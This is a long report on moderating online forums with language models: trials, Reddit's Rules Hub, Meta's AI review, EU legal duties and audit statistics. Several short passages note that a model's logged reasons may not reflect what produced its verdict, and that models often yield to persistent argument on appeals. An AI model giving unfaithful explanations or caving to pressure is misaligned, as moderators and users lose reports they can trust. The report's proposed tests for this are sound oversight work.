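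Posts written with Reddit's guidance received 29% more comments and 36% more upvotes in total. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign of quality. They also point out that posts compete for attention, so the gain would probably shrink if everyone had guidance. Comment counts are an especially poor measure of quality in a political forum, where vicious quarrels also attract many comments.

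### Whether people leave or fall silent

The trials provide little evidence that pre-posting feedback makes people stop taking part, as its critics worry it will. But the trials vary a lot in how well they could have detected such an effect.

| Trial | What the researchers counted | Difference with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| D'Alonzo and colleagues | Comments per person in one paid session | −0.13 from about 7, not significant |
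| Katsaros and colleagues | All replies per person over six weeks | +1.3%, not significant |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Posts submitted over 28 days | −13.0% |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Days active in the community over 28 days | −1.4%, not significant |
| Foote and colleagues | Comments over four weeks | No significant change |

The Twitter figure is the most informative. Its margin of error runs from a loss of about 1% to a gain of about 4%, so a large drop in participation is very unlikely. Prompted users posted fewer offensive replies and just as many replies overall. But they saw an average of only two prompts in six weeks, and nearly all of those prompts were justified, so there is no reason to expect the same tolerance from forum users who are flagged several times a day, often wrongly.

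The figure from the humility trial is weaker evidence about voluntary participation, because people had to leave at least four comments to complete a paid task, so giving up early would have cost them money. The analysis excluded 158 of the 513 people enrolled, including anyone who gave up. The remaining groups were almost equal in size, with 175 people who got feedback and 180 who didn't, so feedback doesn't appear to have driven many people out.

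Hostility apparently drove some participants away. Many of those who met arrogant characters ended their session because they found the conversation too toxic. If a forum drops feedback for fear of silencing people, the hostile comments it lets through can silence people too.

Much of the 13% fall in submitted posts on Reddit may come from fewer resubmissions rather than from people being silenced. Someone whose post is removed for breaking a formatting rule may fix it and submit it again, which counts as two posts, while guidance helps them get it right the first time. The guided group had about 8,200 fewer removed posts and about 1,300 more surviving ones. Some people probably abandoned posts that the community would have liked, but the totals don't show how many.

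Irritated users don't always leave, either. In the trial by Foote and colleagues, 21% of conversations included some hostility towards the chatbot, and people often complained that it was condescending. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" Others said that it lacked the context to judge their comment. Yet the participants kept posting about as much as before. They had agreed to take part, however, and a compulsory conversation might have driven away some of the 88% who ignored or declined the invitation.

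The chatbot's tone seems to affect whether people become hostile. The first version asked people why they had written the comment that moderators removed, and 29% of conversations turned hostile. After the researchers made the chatbot more casual and had it ask about online behaviour in general, the figure dropped to 11%. Some of that drop may be due to a change in who took part, because only 9% of people accepted the gentler invitation, compared with 20% for the blunter one. Even so, a question such as "Did you mean all planning rules?" seems a safer opening than "Why did you misrepresent this person?"

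*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in simulated social media environments. AI-generated summaries raised the quality of people's comments without systematically making them more toxic, but people engaged less. The summaries didn't correct anyone, so people can evidently become less active even without being reprimanded. Fewer but better comments might suit a forum devoted to careful argument, but probably not a platform that earns its money from activity.

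These participation figures are averages, which can stay level while particular people leave. If a model regularly mistakes one member's dry humour for mockery, that member may quit, and a few extra comments from everyone else will hide the loss. None of the figures separates people whom the software flagged correctly from people it flagged by mistake. A forum running its own trial should track those two groups separately and ask the people who stop posting why they left.

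## What deployed systems show

Unlike most of the randomised trials, deployed systems use current models and moderate people who are arguing for their own reasons. But operators rarely leave a comparable group of members unmoderated, and they choose which figures to publish. Much of the evidence also comes from general moderation, where models are used to detect scams, threats or abuse, not to judge whether members interpret each other charitably.

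### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit's Rules Hub brings something close to policy-as-prompt to ordinary forums. In August 2026, Reddit opened it to all newly created communities and said that others would get it later in the year. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, describes a language model that judges whether a post or comment goes against the "intent" of a community's rule, where AutoModerator mostly matches words and patterns. It works like this:

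1. Moderators write the rules and choose which ones the software should enforce.
2. They can try a rule on older posts before switching it on.
3. They decide what happens when the model finds a violation. The software can send the comment to the moderators' queue, filter it or remove it.
4. They can read logs that show why the system acted.

The third step matters most for a charity rule because a forum can tolerate far more mistakes in a review queue than in automatic removals.

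Trying a rule on old posts is a good way to find false alarms. Moderators of a town forum could run a rule against misrepresentation on last year's housing threads and read the comments it flagged. To find strawmen the model had missed, they would also have to read comments it hadn't flagged, because last year's removals would not reliably show which comments broke the rule.

Reddit tested Rules Hub with moderators from more than 700 communities, including members of its Mod Council Network. Those communities are less than 1% of the more than 100,000 on Reddit, and moderators who agree to test a new tool may be unusually keen on it or unusually careful with it. Reddit also says the tool isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. These probably include heated political forums, so even a very successful test would be limited evidence about forums where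 charity rules are hardest to enforce.

Press reports of the launch give no figures for wrong flags, reversed decisions or appeals. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, warns that false positives may increase as moderators become less involved in assessing posts. According to Scott, in *Reddit mods*, a newsletter item, one moderator complained that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their community's eight rules. A Reddit vice-president conceded that the tool was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator. One moderator's complaint is weak evidence about Reddit as a whole, and it concerns which rules the tool can handle, not how well it judges them. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Reddit won't change existing enforcement until moderators have helped to test the replacements, which seems wise.

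PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in March that Reddit was also adding AI-suggested removal reasons to help moderators explain their decisions. These suggestions could save volunteers a lot of typing, though a busy moderator could accept one that is plausible but wrong.

### Discourse's trial and other small forums

Discourse has published the full instructions for a moderator model, which come closer to a charity rule. In spring 2025, one of its staff set up the model on Discourse Meta, the company's own support forum, and described the results in *Experiments with AI based moderation on Discourse Meta*. The model had to rate each post it scanned as urgent, medium, low or "ignore". Any rating except "ignore" sent a short message to a dedicated chat channel. The model never replied in the thread, and human moderators made all the decisions.

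| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct to flag | Name-calling, personal attacks, replies to someone's tone and knee-jerk contradiction | The same, plus subtle dismissiveness or condescension |
| When to choose "ignore" | When a post needs no moderation | Only when a post is clearly valuable |
| What to do in doubt | No specific instruction | Rate the post at least "low" |
| Result | No messages | A much noisier channel |

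The automation flagged nothing under the first prompt, and it was hard to tell why. Discourse Meta is a friendly place, so there may have been nothing to flag, but the staff member wasn't sure that the software was working. They wrote the second prompt to make it "cry wolf", and added a counter showing how often the automation had run. Someone else suggested telling the model to flag an innocent word such as "pineapples". The counter shows that the software is running, and a pineapple alert would show that messages get through, but moderators would have to test the model on condescending comments to find out whether it can recognise them.

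The noise under the second prompt is equally weak evidence about accuracy. The prompt also told the model to flag generic posts, shallow replies and suspected AI writing, and nobody published a count of how many messages were justified. The staff member switched from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the much cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash at around the same time, which may have contributed to the change, but a prompt that treats every doubtful post as a problem is enough to explain the noise.

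The experiment does show that refining a prompt can be slow on a small forum. Discourse's automation couldn't yet run a new prompt over a batch of old posts, so the staff member had to wait for members to misbehave. With only a handful of problems a day, this could take months. Rules Hub's test on older posts removes much of that delay.

The staff member came to think that some moderation doesn't need flags, because it can be enough for moderators to know that something may be going wrong. This approach suits condescension, which careful people often disagree about. A private note that "this exchange may be turning sour" does a member no harm if it is mistaken. But it takes up moderators' attention, and the bot annoyed its creator by raising the same topic twice.

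Neither prompt mentioned misrepresenting what another member had said. The polite reply about scrapping planning rules would therefore have passed the first prompt, and if the second had flagged it, the stated reason would probably not have been misrepresentation.

Another small forum uses a model to explain a rule as well as enforce it. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a moderator describes an agent based on GPT-5.5 that scans topics started by new members for signs of AI writing. The forum automatically flags suspected topics and sends their writers a polite explanation that refers to the guidelines. The moderator had found this work time-consuming and unpleasant because some people argued about being moderated. A charity rule would cause more such arguments, and an automatic message could spare a volunteer the first exchange. But some people who hadn't broken the rule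 would also receive an accusation before any human had read their post.

News sites have used automated scores for longer, mainly to find toxicity. By 2022, more than 100 newsrooms, including *The Washington Post* and *Der Spiegel*, were using Coral, an open-source commenting platform. Coral could use Perspective's score to intervene before a comment broke the rules. Like any toxicity filter, such a system would miss politely worded strawmen.

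### Meta's shift to AI review

The largest deployment has little to do with charitable discussion. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would use more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years, mainly against severe violations such as scams and illegal content. It said it would deploy each system only after it consistently outperformed existing methods. Meta would rely less on outside contractors, but people would still play a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

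Meta's early results came from tasks very different from judging an argument. One system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Other systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. These gains are substantial, but a model has much firmer evidence when it judges a scammer's fake login page than when it judges a sarcastic reply.

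Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported in June, citing Axios, that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review. According to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*, the target was more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year, rather than 90% of staff.

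On 25 November, *The Guardian* reported that several unnamed Meta employees were worried about the results. According to Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, they said the AI had trouble with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed posts it should have left up. They also said that some moderation teams had lost half their staff and that it had become harder for users to get a mistake corrected. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) adds that the employees thought the mistakes could have sweeping political consequences, and that one pointed out that faster systems can make mistakes on a greater scale.

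Meta replied that in its latest tests, the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. The company called claims that enforcement was based on political affiliation baseless and said people could appeal.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose 80% of the posts are in English, and the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than people on those posts but 15% more on the rest. Overall, it would make 13% fewer mistakes (0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1.15 = 0.87), yet people writing in other languages would be worse off. Meta hasn't said that its results break down this way, but the example shows that a lower overall error rate doesn't rule out more mistakes in particular languages.

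A model can also make fewer mistakes than human reviewers but more concentrated ones. Among a thousand reviewers, many will read a political slogan correctly, and the rest will misread it in different ways. A single model that misreads the slogan may remove nearly every post containing it, perhaps in the week before an election. The political danger therefore depends on whether the errors are concentrated, which a count of mistakes doesn't measure.

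Meta cut staff and introduced AI in the same period, so understaffing could explain some of what the employees saw. Some of the problems are also older than the AI systems. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, which criticizes the cuts, says that understaffing, inconsistent enforcement and inadequate responses to appeals had long been common on large platforms. A forum that uses a language model to moderate but keeps its human moderators may avoid much of the trouble at Meta.

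### Comments on either side of a cut-off

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) measured the effects of automated enforcement without running an experiment. They used the fact that Facebook's software acted on comments only when their score passed a cut-off. They studied 412 million public comments by 1.3 million adult US users between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for violence and incitement. Above one cut-off, the software hid the comment unless readers changed a setting. Above a higher cut-off, it deleted the comment and warned the writer.

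A comment that scores just above the deletion cut-off is much like one that scores just below it, but Facebook is far more likely to delete the first. Comparing what happens after the two comes close to a randomised trial. The researchers call this a fuzzy regression discontinuity design. It is fuzzy because the cut-off doesn't settle every case, since users may report a comment below it and another system may exempt one above it. The estimate allows for this by dividing one jump by another:

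effect of a deletion = change in later rule-breaking at the cut-off ÷ change in the share of comments deleted at the cut-off

For example, suppose Facebook deletes 20% of comments just below the cut-off and 70% of those just above it. Suppose also that the people who wrote the comments below the cut-off go on to break the rules 0.40 times on average, and those above it 0.35 times. Dividing the 0.05 drop in violations by the 0.5 rise in the deletion rate shows that each deletion prevents about 0.1 violations.

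In Facebook threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by people other than its writer. In longer threads, the effect wasn't statistically significant. People whose comments were deleted also broke the rules less often afterwards, and this improvement lasted. They posted less at first, but their activity gradually returned to about its earlier level. Hiding comments had small effects that could have been due to chance.

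This is some of the best evidence that automated removal can improve conduct without permanently silencing people. It also suggests that early action matters, since an insult deleted early can't provoke later commenters. But in heated forums, the threads that most need moderation are often long, and deletion had no clear effect in long threads.

The difference between the effects of hiding and deletion should also be interpreted cautiously. Deletion came with a warning, which may explain much of the difference, and the comments near the two cut-offs had different scores. Hiding uncharitable comments may still spare a forum's readers, but the forum shouldn't assume that the writers will learn anything.

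A deeper problem is that the researchers measured rule-breaking by counting later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, so someone who learned to phrase a threat in a way the software missed would look reformed. This matters more for charity rules than for incitement rules, because contempt is much easier to phrase politely. The results also apply only to comments close to the cut-offs. The classifier judged violence, and a person who accepts that they shouldn't have threatened someone may not accept that they were condescending.

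In a newer study, *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They used account names to sort the accounts that announced removals into bots, shared moderator-team accounts and personal accounts. Removals by bots were followed by the most compliance and the least self-censorship (a steep fall in posting). Removals by team accounts were followed by the most self-censorship.

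It would be convenient for forums if people took correction better from software, but the study gives only weak support for that. Zhou and colleagues calculated compliance as

P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance)),

where resistance means an unusually high rate of further moderation. At least half the people in all three groups had no further moderation at all, so the bots' advantage on compliance comes largely from people continuing to post. The researchers also examined different kinds of violation separately, but even within one kind, moderators may leave simple cases to bots and handle the bitter ones themselves. Most importantly, a bot in this study was any account with "bot" or "auto" in its name. Many of those probably matched keywords and enforced concrete rules, which writers have less reason to dispute than a charge of unfairness.

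Longer explanations and direct address were associated with less resistance after routine violations, but could backfire after serious ones. Only 33 of the 480 interactions tested between explanation and offence remained significant after correction for the number of tests, so a forum shouldn't build its messages around any single one. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) cites other research in which posts with warning labels got more engagement than unlabelled ones. A public label such as "this may be a strawman" could similarly draw more people into the quarrel, although moderators in that research may have labelled posts that were already attracting attention.

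### What operators' figures leave out

Suppose the town forum's software removes 400 comments in a month, members appeal 20 of the removals, and moderators reverse ten. The forum could truthfully report that it reversed only 2.5% of removals, and a critic could reply that half of all appeals succeeded, but neither figure establishes the software's error rate. Assuming moderators decided every appeal correctly, the software made ten mistakes if everyone with a good case appealed, and 200 if the unappealed removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

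Moderators who see the model's verdict before they decide may also defer to it, so a low reversal rate doesn't prove that the model is accurate. The Next Web mentions Wharton research in which people accepted AI outputs 80% of the time, though not in moderation.

Missed violations are harder to detect than mistaken removals because they leave no entry in the moderation log. Suppose a model removes 400 comments, 360 of them correctly. Its recall is 90% if it missed 40 other violations and 47% if it missed 400, but the log is the same in both cases. Member reports would reveal some of the missed comments, but people tend to report attacks on their own side, and a polite strawman may get no reports.

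Violations can fall without anyone behaving better. Suppose 20 members write half of a forum's uncharitable comments in equal shares. If ten of them leave, violations fall by a quarter while everyone else behaves as before. Some operators would welcome that, but it would be a problem if the ten left because the model kept flagging their dialect or politics. The total number of violations wouldn't show why they left. It also leaves out people who read a few automated reprimands and decided never to join.

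An operator's totals also don't show what would have happened without the model. A heated thread about a proposed block of flats, for example, will probably calm down after the council votes, whatever the software does. The comparison is especially difficult for Rules Hub in new communities, which have no earlier period to compare with. The randomised trial of Post Guidance avoided this problem by leaving some people without the tool, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could attribute a 9.4% fall in user reports to it.

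Outsiders may soon find it harder to fill these gaps on Reddit. Zhou and colleagues relied on an archive of Reddit data that someone outside the company compiled. The Next Web reports that Reddit is restricting public access through its API, the interface that lets other software read and act on the site, and will eventually move all trusted automation onto its own platform. Unless Reddit exempts researchers, it may be the only one able to evaluate the moderator model it runs.

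## Oversight, appeals and audits

A forum that moderates with a prompted language model still has to decide who may change the prompt, who hears complaints and how to detect the model's mistakes. Neumann and colleagues argue that a better-worded prompt can't settle these questions, because moderation is also how a community governs itself. The meaning of a rule changes as moderators debate hard cases and members appeal decisions.

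Their technical objection is that a model may not always follow a forum's instructions, because instructions from the model's developer take priority. If the developer tells the model to stay out of political disputes, for example, it may avoid finding that one side misquoted the other, and the forum's moderators may never learn why. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, ECNL's report on moderation and human rights, points out that developers' training choices affect many platforms at once, because most platforms adapt an existing model. If one forum's model misjudges someone's style, the next forum's model may do the same.

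Moderators may also change the rules to suit the model. Suppose it keeps missing polite strawmen, and they replace "represent other people's views in a way they would recognise" with "quote the sentence you are answering", which software can check. The new rule might be good, but the community would have adopted it to fit one model's limits and might rewrite it again for the next model. Moderators who no longer judge ordinary cases also lose practice and become less able to judge hard cases or notice the model's mistakes. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist people, partly because a model can't take responsibility for a decision.

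These objections were made without measurements. The technical one has the most support, since different models given the same judgement policy behaved very differently in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The claims about rewritten rules and lost practice are plausible but still need testing on a real forum.

### The case for written rules and logged reasons

The opposing case is that a model's decisions are easier to audit than a volunteer's. A volunteer moderator may remove a comment without recording why, and colleagues may never hear about it. A model can attach a reason to every verdict, and moderators can run the same comment again with one word changed to see whether the verdict changes, which they can't do with a decision a volunteer made last month.

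Legal theory gives this case some support. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual contrast between a rule, such as a 50 mph speed limit, and a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Monitoring how people apply a rule is usually easier, because applying a rule means sorting cases into categories instead of weighing many considerations.

But Keydar and colleagues argue that language models undo much of this advantage. Facebook's written policy on hate speech became more rule-like over the years, while its automated enforcement came to resemble the application of a standard. They call the result "rules by the millions", a vast network of tiny rules that the model adapts to each context and that nobody can read. A charity norm is already closer to a standard, since "the strongest plausible interpretation" is about as precise as "unreasonable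 speed". A forum that enforces one therefore has less of a mismatch between its written policy and its enforcement than Facebook does, but it also gains less from writing the norm down.

Logged reasons also may not be what produced the verdict. Moderators can check this by putting the same reply under two different comments, as in the earlier test for strawmen. Suppose the model flags a reply and logs the reason that the resident never proposed scrapping planning rules. If it still flags the reply under a comment where the resident did propose that, the logged reason doesn't explain the verdict.

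Defenders of prompts would need to show that logged reasons usually pass this test, and that people who read the logs find mistakes they would otherwise have missed. Critics would need to show that communities get worse at governing themselves after adopting a model. A researcher could ask moderators to judge 100 old comments unaided before their forum adopts a model and again a year later, and do the same on a forum without one. If only the moderators with the model became less consistent, that would support the worry that moderators lose practice. The edit history of the rules would show how often moderators had reworded them to suit the model.

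### What help moderators want

Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, report on a study by Jigsaw and ReD Associates, a research consultancy. The researchers spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 members from 13 communities on Reddit, Discord, Slack, Mastodon and Bluesky. Nine moderators then joined Jigsaw's product managers and engineers for a two-day workshop.

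The moderators wanted help understanding comments faster, not software that removes them automatically. They wanted to see a member's history and earlier warnings, summaries of past decisions in similar cases, and alerts about patterns they had learned to notice. Several independently sketched a tool that would put a member's record on one page. In one community about gender and identity, for example, a member's long personal story included the words "I'm a real woman". A moderator couldn't tell whether this was an affirmation or a jab at trans women until they looked at the member's profile and found activity in anti-trans spaces.

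That example should slightly worry a forum that has charity norms. The writer's history may have revealed what they meant, but reading an ambiguous sentence in the worst light because of where the writer spends time is close to what those norms forbid. A forum could give the model earlier warnings from its own threads and leave out what members do elsewhere.

Abonizio and colleagues distinguish shielding (removing harmful content and people) from shepherding (coaching well-meaning members). The moderators often found shepherding the most meaningful part of the job and didn't want to automate it, though they did want editable templates for explaining rules. Pre-posting feedback is the use of a model that does the least harm when the model is wrong, but it automates shepherding and so takes over work moderators would like to keep.

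All 13 communities also relaxed their written rules in certain places or at certain times. A Discord community about UFOs banned personal attacks but had a conflict channel where members called each other names for hours, though moderators still removed slurs and bullying. A model given only the published rules would flag most of that channel. This weakens the case for inspecting written rules, because moderators may enforce different ones.

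The study is small, and Jigsaw was developing a product. Its prototype let moderators write rules in ordinary language and test them on old posts. Moderators who tried it became less sceptical of AI, but they did so at a workshop with the prototype's makers. After early tests raised concerns about misuse, Jigsaw deployed the tool first with professional safety teams instead of the volunteer moderators who had helped design it.

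### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) sets minimum requirements for how services that host users' content explain moderation decisions. A service that removes, hides or demotes a comment, or suspends an account, for breaking its rules must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons if it has their contact details. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule and how the comment broke it, any use of automated tools to find the comment or decide what to do about it, and the ways to challenge the decision.

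The notice "We removed your comment because it was uncharitable" would probably fall short of the statement of reasons the Act requires. "You wrote that the resident wants to scrap planning rules altogether, but they proposed only flats near the station" would come much closer if the forum also disclosed that a language model found the comment and explained how to appeal. Pre-posting feedback probably doesn't require a statement, because advice that a writer can ignore isn't on the Act's list of restrictions.

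Online platforms must also let people complain free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the decisions can't be fully automated. This rule covers only complaints, so a platform may still let a model remove comments by itself. The rule also seems to allow a model to draft the answer and an employee to approve it, which is a weak safeguard if the employee doesn't review the drafts carefully.

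Small firms are exempt from many of these rules unless they run a very large platform. Broadly, the EU defines a small firm as one with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets.

| Duty | Applies to micro and small firms? |
|---|---|
| Give reasons for restrictions and disclose automated means | Yes |
| Publish reports with the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation | No |
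| Run a complaint system whose decisions aren't solely automated | No |
| Engage with a certified outside body if a user takes a dispute there | No |

A member of a small company's forum therefore has a right to reasons but no right under the Act to have a person reconsider the decision. On larger platforms, the outside body can't impose a binding settlement, but the platform has to pay its fees if the user wins. After a warning, platforms must also temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Forums of any size could adopt that rule against malicious reporting.

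### The Oversight Board's work in 2026

The Oversight Board, a body of 20 experts, makes binding decisions on individual posts on Meta's platforms. It also makes policy recommendations, to which Meta must respond. At the start of 2026, one of its co-chairs announced in *What We're Working on Next* that the Board would do more work on AI (Carozza, 2026).

Meta set out its plans for AI review in March. Within days, the Oversight Board's four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They called for regular audits of actual performance, published test results and independent oversight, whether software or people make the decisions.

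The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) followed in July. It evaluated models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it concerns what models will write, not how they moderate. On 1 October, the Board announced a study of moderation by LLMs in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) and invited public comments. It wants views on, among other things, when a system should pass cases to people, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the models. The Board will also draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system.

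The Board has so far asked questions about moderator models but has not ruled on them, and its report had apparently not appeared by early December. Confidential access should let it see more than outsiders can, but outsiders can check its conclusions only if Meta publishes the underlying figures.

A forum could draw on two submissions to the Board. SMEX (2026), commenting on account penalties, asks for notices that give reasons and an accessible way to challenge the decision. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) raises the issue of inconsistent enforcement against accounts with large followings. A forum whose prompt includes a member's reputation or follower count should check whether the model treats well-known members more leniently.

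### Introducing a model in stages

A forum can limit the damage from mistakes by giving the model more influence only after it has done well with less.

| Stage | What the model does | What moderators need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Past comments | Judges old threads | Whether its verdicts match those of moderators who reread the comments |
| Silent running | Judges new comments, but nobody acts on its verdicts | Whether it copes with current disputes |
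| Feedback | Advises writers before they post | Whether people fix the problem, ignore the advice or leave |
| Penalties | Refers serious cases to moderators | Whether they would have reached the same decision unaided |

For the first stage, moderators should improve the prompt on one batch of old comments and test it on another, so that a prompt that happens to suit the first batch doesn't get an inflated score. Two moderators should judge each test comment separately, because how often they disagree shows how much agreement they can reasonably expect from the model. At a minute per comment, judging 400 comments takes the two of them about 13 hours in total.

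During silent running, the software records its verdicts but hides them from the moderators, who might otherwise defer to them. It makes sense to set the pass mark beforehand, for example that the model must disagree with moderators no more often than they disagree with each other. Volunteers may resent a month of extra work with no help from the software, but testing on old threads can't show how the model will handle a new in-joke or a by-election.

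A forum should first use the model live to give feedback, where mistakes do the least harm. It could leave most of the work of guiding discussion to people by limiting the model to one short question and having a moderator take over if the exchange continued. Careful people often disagree about condescension and mockery, so a forum could reasonably limit the model to feedback when applying rules against them.

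Removals, mutes and bans need a person's decision. The moderator should read the thread and record a decision before seeing the model's verdict. This takes longer than approving a recommendation, but it makes moderators less likely to defer to the model and keeps them in practice, which addresses part of the critique by Neumann and colleagues. An emergency may justify an exception. In the study by Abonizio and colleagues, a moderator from an area prone to natural disasters would accept an overly strict model if a hurricane cut off the whole team. The model could then hide comments temporarily, and the team could review them all when it returned.

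Appeals should go to someone other than the person who imposed the penalty. A model can collect the relevant comments, but it shouldn't decide the appeal, since current models often give in to persistent argument. The number of appeals also limits how much a forum can automate. In the earlier example of a quiet forum, the model wrongly flagged 475 of 10,000 comments. If the software hid all of them and a fifth of the writers appealed, moderators would have 95 appeals to hear on those comments alone. At ten minutes each, they would take about 16 hours. A forum that can't spare that time shouldn't hide comments automatically. Large companies can run short of staff too. According to Dupré, a Meta employee tried to report a problem to certain teams and found that those teams no longer existed.

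The forum also needs to keep the model version and prompt fixed, and to record both with every verdict, along with the context the model received. Providers eventually withdraw old versions, so a forum that wants long-term stability may prefer a model it can download. Changing the prompt effectively changes the rules, so members should be able to see who approved the change and why. Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators prefer to keep their prompts secret to make evasion harder. A forum could publish the rules and definitions from its prompt while keeping its test comments private.

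Any change to the model, prompt, software or context calls for a retest on the same comments, including matched pairs. Comparing overall accuracy isn't enough, because two versions that are each wrong on 10% of comments can give different verdicts on as many as 20%. Moderators should look at the verdicts that changed. Suppose 30 of 400 change, 10 for the better and 20 for the worse. If neither version were better, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 10% of the time. This doesn't prove a decline, but it is a good reason to keep the old version while testing more comments.

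### How many comments to check

Once the model is running, the forum needs regular audits. Suppose it picks 400 flags at random, and reviewers who haven't seen the model's reasons judge 40 of them wrong. The error rate is 10%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the error rate and n is the number of flags checked. With p = 0.10 and n = 400, the margin is about 3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. Halving the margin takes four times as many flags.

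Comparing error rates between political sides takes a much larger sample. With 100 flags from each side, the margin of error is about 6 points for each side's rate and about 8 for the difference between them. If 8% of one side's flags and 13% of the other's were wrong, the forum couldn't distinguish that 5-point gap from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%, it would need nearly 700 flags per side. If two reviewers each spent a minute on every flag, that would take about 47 hours of work in total. Matched pairs take less work and test for bias more directly, because the share of wrong flags also depends on how often each side breaks the rules.

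An audit limited to flags can't detect missed violations, so the forum must also sample comments that the model passed. Suppose the forum gets 100,000 comments a year and the model flags 4,000. If 10% of the flags are wrong, 3,600 are right. Reviewers then read 400 of the 96,000 unflagged comments and find that 8 of them, or 2%, break a rule. That implies about 1,920 missed violations, so the model catches about 65% of all violations. The estimate is rough because, with a sample this small, the true rate among unflagged comments could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%, which would mean the model catches between about 50% and 80%. Even so, the forum would learn that the model probably misses at least a fifth of violations.

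A forum should publish its counts because an error rate can be calculated in more than one way. In this example, 10% of flags are wrong, but the model flags only about 0.4% of acceptable comments (400 out of roughly 94,500). An operator could present either percentage as the "possible rate of error" that the Digital Services Act requires larger services to report.

Reviewers should come from both sides of the forum's main disputes, and a forum that wants an outside view could swap samples with another forum's moderators. Reviewers should receive flagged and unflagged comments in one mixed batch, so they can't tell what the model decided. To find more missed violations for the same effort, the forum can sample extra comments from heated threads, or comments that scored just below the cut-off, as long as it weights each group correctly when estimating the total. The sample should still include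 some comments that the model confidently passed, because these may well include politely worded strawman arguments.
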